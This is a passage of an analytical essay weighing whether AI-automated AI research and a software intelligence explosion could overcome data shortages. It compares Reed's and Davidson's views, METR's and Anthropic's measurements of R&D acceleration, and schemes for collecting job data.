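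Breaking into computers also suits current training, because a program can check each attack and a model can repeat it. Other dangerous projects are harder to practise, and some include steps that could hold up the whole project. Making a pathogen, for example, takes laboratory work as well as an understanding of the biology. In the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it, but the trial was too small, and the models it used are now too old, for this result to be very reassuring.

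## Whether automated AI research would close the gaps

AI research differs from the other missing skills because automating it could give AI systems the rest. If AI systems could do everything an AI company's researchers do, they could look for better ways to learn. A system that learns much better might then pick up management, manual work or the habits of one office from the few examples available of each. On this view, developers need a training signal only for AI research, not for every skill.

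The fast version of this idea is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems improve it faster, and progress accelerates without matching growth in hardware. Two essays from 2026 disagree about whether this would close the gaps. In May, Reed argues that it would not, because most skills depend on information that only real use of AI can produce. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, published in September, Tom Davidson argues that a shortage of data would slow the explosion without stopping it. The table compares the steps of Reed's argument with Davidson's answers to objections of this kind.

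| The case for waiting on deployment | The reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets good at most things without practice. | An efficient learner needs far less practice than today's models. |
| AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. | People could record it within months. |
| Better sample efficiency is no help where no data exists. | Companies can collect the data once they have the learner. |
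| Simulations can't supply the data. | Simulations only have to be good enough to develop the learner, with some real tasks as a check. |
| Superintelligence in most fields therefore has to wait for deployment. | Deployment comes after the explosion, and in competitive industries AI learns most work within about a year. |

Reed and Davidson both think that today's models transfer what they learn poorly, and that a system needs real information about a job to do it well. They disagree about when companies must collect that information. Reed thinks companies need information from across the economy before they can build a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Davidson thinks they could first build an excellent learner inside a data centre and collect the remaining information afterwards.

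### How much AI research AI already does

AI first has to become good enough at AI research, and Davidson concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay this. He distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A company lacks quantity when it needs more of what it already has, such as more coding exercises of the same difficulty. It lacks quality when it needs better examples of a skill, such as an expert's solution instead of a student's. It lacks coverage when its data leaves something out altogether. For instance, it may have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

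AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates good research judgement. Davidson thinks that if reinforcement learning keeps transferring poorly to other tasks, companies may need data on most parts of a researcher's work, which they could get by recording screens or building practice environments. Reed expects the same obstacle, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Researchers also coordinate dozens of projects and run computing clusters the size of small cities, and much of what they know about how to do this exists only in their heads.

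Even so, AI companies are better placed to fill this gap than to fill any other. They employ the researchers, own the records of past experiments and can see where a model fails. Reed treats coding as an exception to his argument because a company such as Anthropic is its own customer for it.

Anthropic uses an R&D Automation Index, based on a scale from Epoch AI, to track how much of its AI research and development is automated. The scale runs from AL0, for work done without AI, to AL5, for work AI does alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of this work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic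 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

The index measures who does the work but doesn't show how much faster the work goes. METR investigated the pace between 12 August and 29 October, using Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the models' scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo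 de sus modelos* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but is very unsure of that share.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if the pace rose by 90% and AI caused four-fifths of the rise, AI alone raised it by about 72%, which is less than a doubling. But the interval allows a rise of 50% to 180%, which would put AI's contribution between 40% and 144%, so AI may already have doubled the pace.

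METR's figure is the best available, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

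Diario Popular reports two further warnings from METR. Progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The second warning matters more here because the index would still show a doubling if automated research mainly improved skills that already had a training signal. The result is therefore very weak evidence about the missing skills.

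In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Even if the answer were accurate, research wouldn't go 12 times as fast, because it also needs computing power. Davidson assumes, very roughly, that researchers' work accounts for half of software progress. Ten times as much work then speeds up software progress by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. He puts the effect on overall AI progress at about 2, which is what we would get if software accounted for half of it: (3.2 + 1) / 2 = 2.1. By the same calculation, 12 times as much work would give 2.2, close to METR's 1.9.

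OpenAI's target, as quoted by The Indian Express, is "making strong progress" towards an AI system that can advance deep learning research by March 2028.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

For AI research to speed up explosively, rather than double in pace once, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, even though the easiest discoveries come first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham for METR, introduces a paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself.

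Suppose that AI systems do all the research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. What happens next depends on r, the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

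| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.67 | 1.41 | 37 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 510 years |

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which puts r above 1. It concludes that AI systems that could automate all of AI development could produce dramatically better AI systems within months on the same computers.

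Limited computing power may undermine this result. A summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. If the amount of computing is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), a 26% rise, which is a third of a doubling. The effective value of r therefore falls to a third, so 1.2 becomes 0.4, well below the threshold for an explosion. Davidson raises the related problem that some new techniques help only in larger training runs. If progress were half as fast without them, r would halve. He accepts that this could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but he counts it as a shortage of computing rather than data.

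He expects data to cause two smaller slowdowns. Companies now improve their data by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the best people, it would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

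The other slowdown, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax", comes from new ideas. Models understand the Transformer, the design behind current language models, because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI system invents a successor, no such writing exists, and a few AI-written papers are not enough because models need many examples to learn from. The system may even become a worse researcher for a while, because it understands its own inventions less well than human ones.

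Davidson would be surprised if these slowdowns more than doubled the length of the explosion. He also thinks progress would still accelerate, because the slowdowns would lengthen every step by a similar proportion. In his example, without a shortage it takes four months to get from human-level AI to somewhat better AI, and one more month to get to superintelligence. With a shortage, the steps take six months and one and a half. The proportion could grow if each new design has less in common with anything people have written about, but in this example the second step would have to take six months, four times as long, to cancel the acceleration.

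*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that there isn't yet enough evidence to forecast how automated AI research will develop. It warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Even a successful intelligence explosion would at first produce only an excellent AI researcher. Davidson argues that the same advances could then produce a good shopkeeper, because a training algorithm can work in more areas than a network it trains. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train networks to master both games. The Transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for hunting on the savanna, but people also use it to do string theory.

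In Davidson's first two examples, a method worked in a new field because that field had a perfect simulator or a lot of data. His argument needs methods to transfer to fields that have no such simulator and very little data, which neither example shows. AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game and played millions of games in which the winner was always clear, and nobody could train it to run a café that way. The Transformer carried over to robots, but robot developers still had to collect tens of thousands of hours of recordings.

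RLVR also shows that an algorithm can depend on the conditions its inventors had in mind, because its standard version needs several attempts at the same problem.

The human brain is a much better precedent, because it learns many unfamiliar skills from little experience. It proves that such a learner can exist. But how quickly automated researchers would find one depends partly on whether they could recognise it.

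### Choosing a learner without the tasks it is for

Reed asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without varied real problems to try them on. Suppose that Claude 8 is trying to improve Claude 9's chances of becoming president. It can see Claude 9's score on a test of becoming president, but not what voters would do. If it keeps whatever changes raise the score, Claude 9 may get better at the test but no better at winning elections. Reed calls this the "Goodhart singularity" in the paper's title, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

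Davidson proposes testing each learner on tasks that played no part in its development. Researchers might develop one using mathematics and coding, then measure how quickly it learned World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, old government IT systems and a few real jobs. If it learned slowly, they would revise it and try again. He points out that evolution never selected hunters' brains for their ability to do physics, whereas AI companies could aim for transfer to new tasks and measure it.

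A simple calculation shows how much depends on the choice of test. Suppose that researchers try 1,000 learning algorithms and keep the one that learns digital tasks best. If ability follows a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical candidate at those tasks. Its expected lead at learning real jobs is

3.2 × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between learning digital tasks and learning real jobs. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected lead is 2.6 standard deviations, and with 0.3 it is about 1. Trying a million algorithms would raise the 3.2 only to 4.9, so a million candidates with the poor test would give a lead of 1.5, less than 1,000 candidates with the good one. Fast, cheap AI researchers could multiply the candidates easily, but they would gain more from better tests.

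Reed's argument assumes a correlation near zero and Davidson's assumes a high one, but neither gives an estimate. A correlation near zero seems unlikely, because some parts of learning, such as noticing a mistake or remembering a correction, are useful almost everywhere. But digital tasks usually give quick results and can be restarted without penalty, so a learner chosen for its success at them could depend on both.

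Researchers could make the tests more realistic by hiding the score until the end, allowing only one attempt and changing the conditions partway through. A simulated café with these features could show whether a learner notices that it has no sales figures for the hours when it was closed, but not whether real customers would come during those hours. A data centre could therefore probably produce a much better learner, but its owners would need to test it on real work to find out how much better.

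### Whether models have been learning from less

Past gains in computing efficiency are less encouraging than they look, because a model can use less computing without learning from fewer examples. According to Reed, optimists point out that DeepSeek matched GPT-4's abilities with a fraction of the computing. Reed also cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the improvement in ability per unit of computing to better data instead of better algorithms.

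Davidson finds it quite plausible that better data explains a large part of these gains, and says it is unclear how much, if at all, the sample efficiency of language models has increased. This weakens his case, because forecasts of an explosion, including his own, extend the trend in software progress. If companies achieved much of that progress by finding better text and hiring experts, automated researchers can't continue it just by inventing algorithms. He replies that companies have been getting close to the limits of human data in many areas for some time. If progress there hasn't slowed, which he considers plausible, the effect must be small.

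In a note to the essay, Davidson estimates that language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Closing that gap in training alone would require doubling sample efficiency 17 to 20 times, but this may not be necessary, since models already learn much more efficiently within a session than in training. Davidson also expects help from synthetic data, from methods being tried for learning on the job, and perhaps from completely different designs. He thinks some combination will reach human efficiency, though he bases this on how promising the ideas seem rather than on a projection from measurements.

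An experiment could settle part of the dispute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data by training old and new algorithms on identical data and seeing how much of the improvement remains.

### What only real customers can reveal

Even a perfect learner would need data to learn from. Reed, drawing on the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, argues that no simulator can supply customers' reactions to a new product. He adds that AI may change which tasks the economy needs, which would make data from before its arrival out of date.

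He illustrates the problem with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, then finds within minutes of starting that his plans bear almost no relation to what the other players do. He expects a superintelligence that has learned only in a data centre to run into much the same problem in the real world.

The example shows that preparation alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much real experience a system would need. A good player watches what the others do and changes plan. An AI system that learned efficiently could do the same with customers, so the market argument doesn't show that learning from them must take years.

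Self-driving cars suggest that learning from real-world practice can be slow even for well-funded companies. An article in Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that the kind of improvement AlphaZero made in hours took decades on the road, because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. The article adds that a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Davidson argues that AI research will produce a learner more like the teenager. If it doesn't, AI may take as long to learn other jobs as it has to learn driving.

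### Recording a thousand people at each job

Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. This would give

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

of experience, or about eight 40-year careers. For a thousand occupations, a million people would have to take part. At 167 working hours a month, they would record about 670 million hours, somewhat less than the 876 million in Goldberg's data gap for robots. That would be an enormous project, but not an impossible one for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing.

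Each recording is short, however large the total. If a thousand café managers wore cameras from June to September, the recordings would include no winter and would not show whether a decision had turned out well a year later. Old accounts and emails could fill in some of the later results, but they would omit much of what the managers saw and said.

Recordings also contain much less information about a single workplace. Davidson accepts that AI would have to learn skills specific to one role by shadowing the person who does the job, as an apprentice would, and that this would take longer.

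Transformer reports that Reed expects the practical difficulties to add years. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he thinks a company would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use the data. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI developers, told the outlet that human expertise already limits how fast his company works. Recordings of experts at work are also probably too unstructured for current training methods. An AI that learns more efficiently might cope with messy recordings, as people do, so this evidence counts more against collecting data before the explosion than after it.

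### Firms that keep their data

The data for many jobs belongs to firms that have good reasons to withhold it. An AI system that learns the methods that set a firm apart could pass them on to the firm's competitors. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. AI companies guard their own data just as carefully, as Scale AI found when it became linked to Meta.

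Davidson expects firms to change their minds as the rewards grow. An AI company that could use a firm's data across the whole economy might offer the firm more than all the profits it expects to make in future, perhaps in shares. Such a deal can still fail. Davidson gives the example of three companies that make bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, each earning $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry's profits would rise to $9, or $3 each if shared equally. If only two sold, profits would rise to $5, but the third company would control the one scarce ingredient and could take $4. Each company would do better by refusing while the others sold. The two sellers would be left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before, so they might not sell either. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

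He puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which an AI system is trained on one firm's data and works only for that firm. The firm keeps its advantage, but the system learns more slowly than it would from the combined data of many firms. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a similar plan in his newsletter. The startup Noeri has raised $110 million to develop models that rely on the proprietary data of separate organisations. The funding shows that investors find the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that firms will hand over their data.

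Employees may resist training their replacements, and firms may not trust the AI company to keep its word. Davidson argues that competition would overcome this, because once one firm in an industry adopted such a system, the others would struggle to hold out. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. The argument is much weaker for a hospital or a government department, which can refuse for years without losing its customers to a rival.

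Reed thinks that organisations with valuable data have more power than they realise and should use it. He also thinks AI companies could avoid negotiating with them by going into business themselves, one industry at a time, or by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. The AI companies would then own all the data, including the records of their own failures, but they would still have to wait for the businesses to trade.
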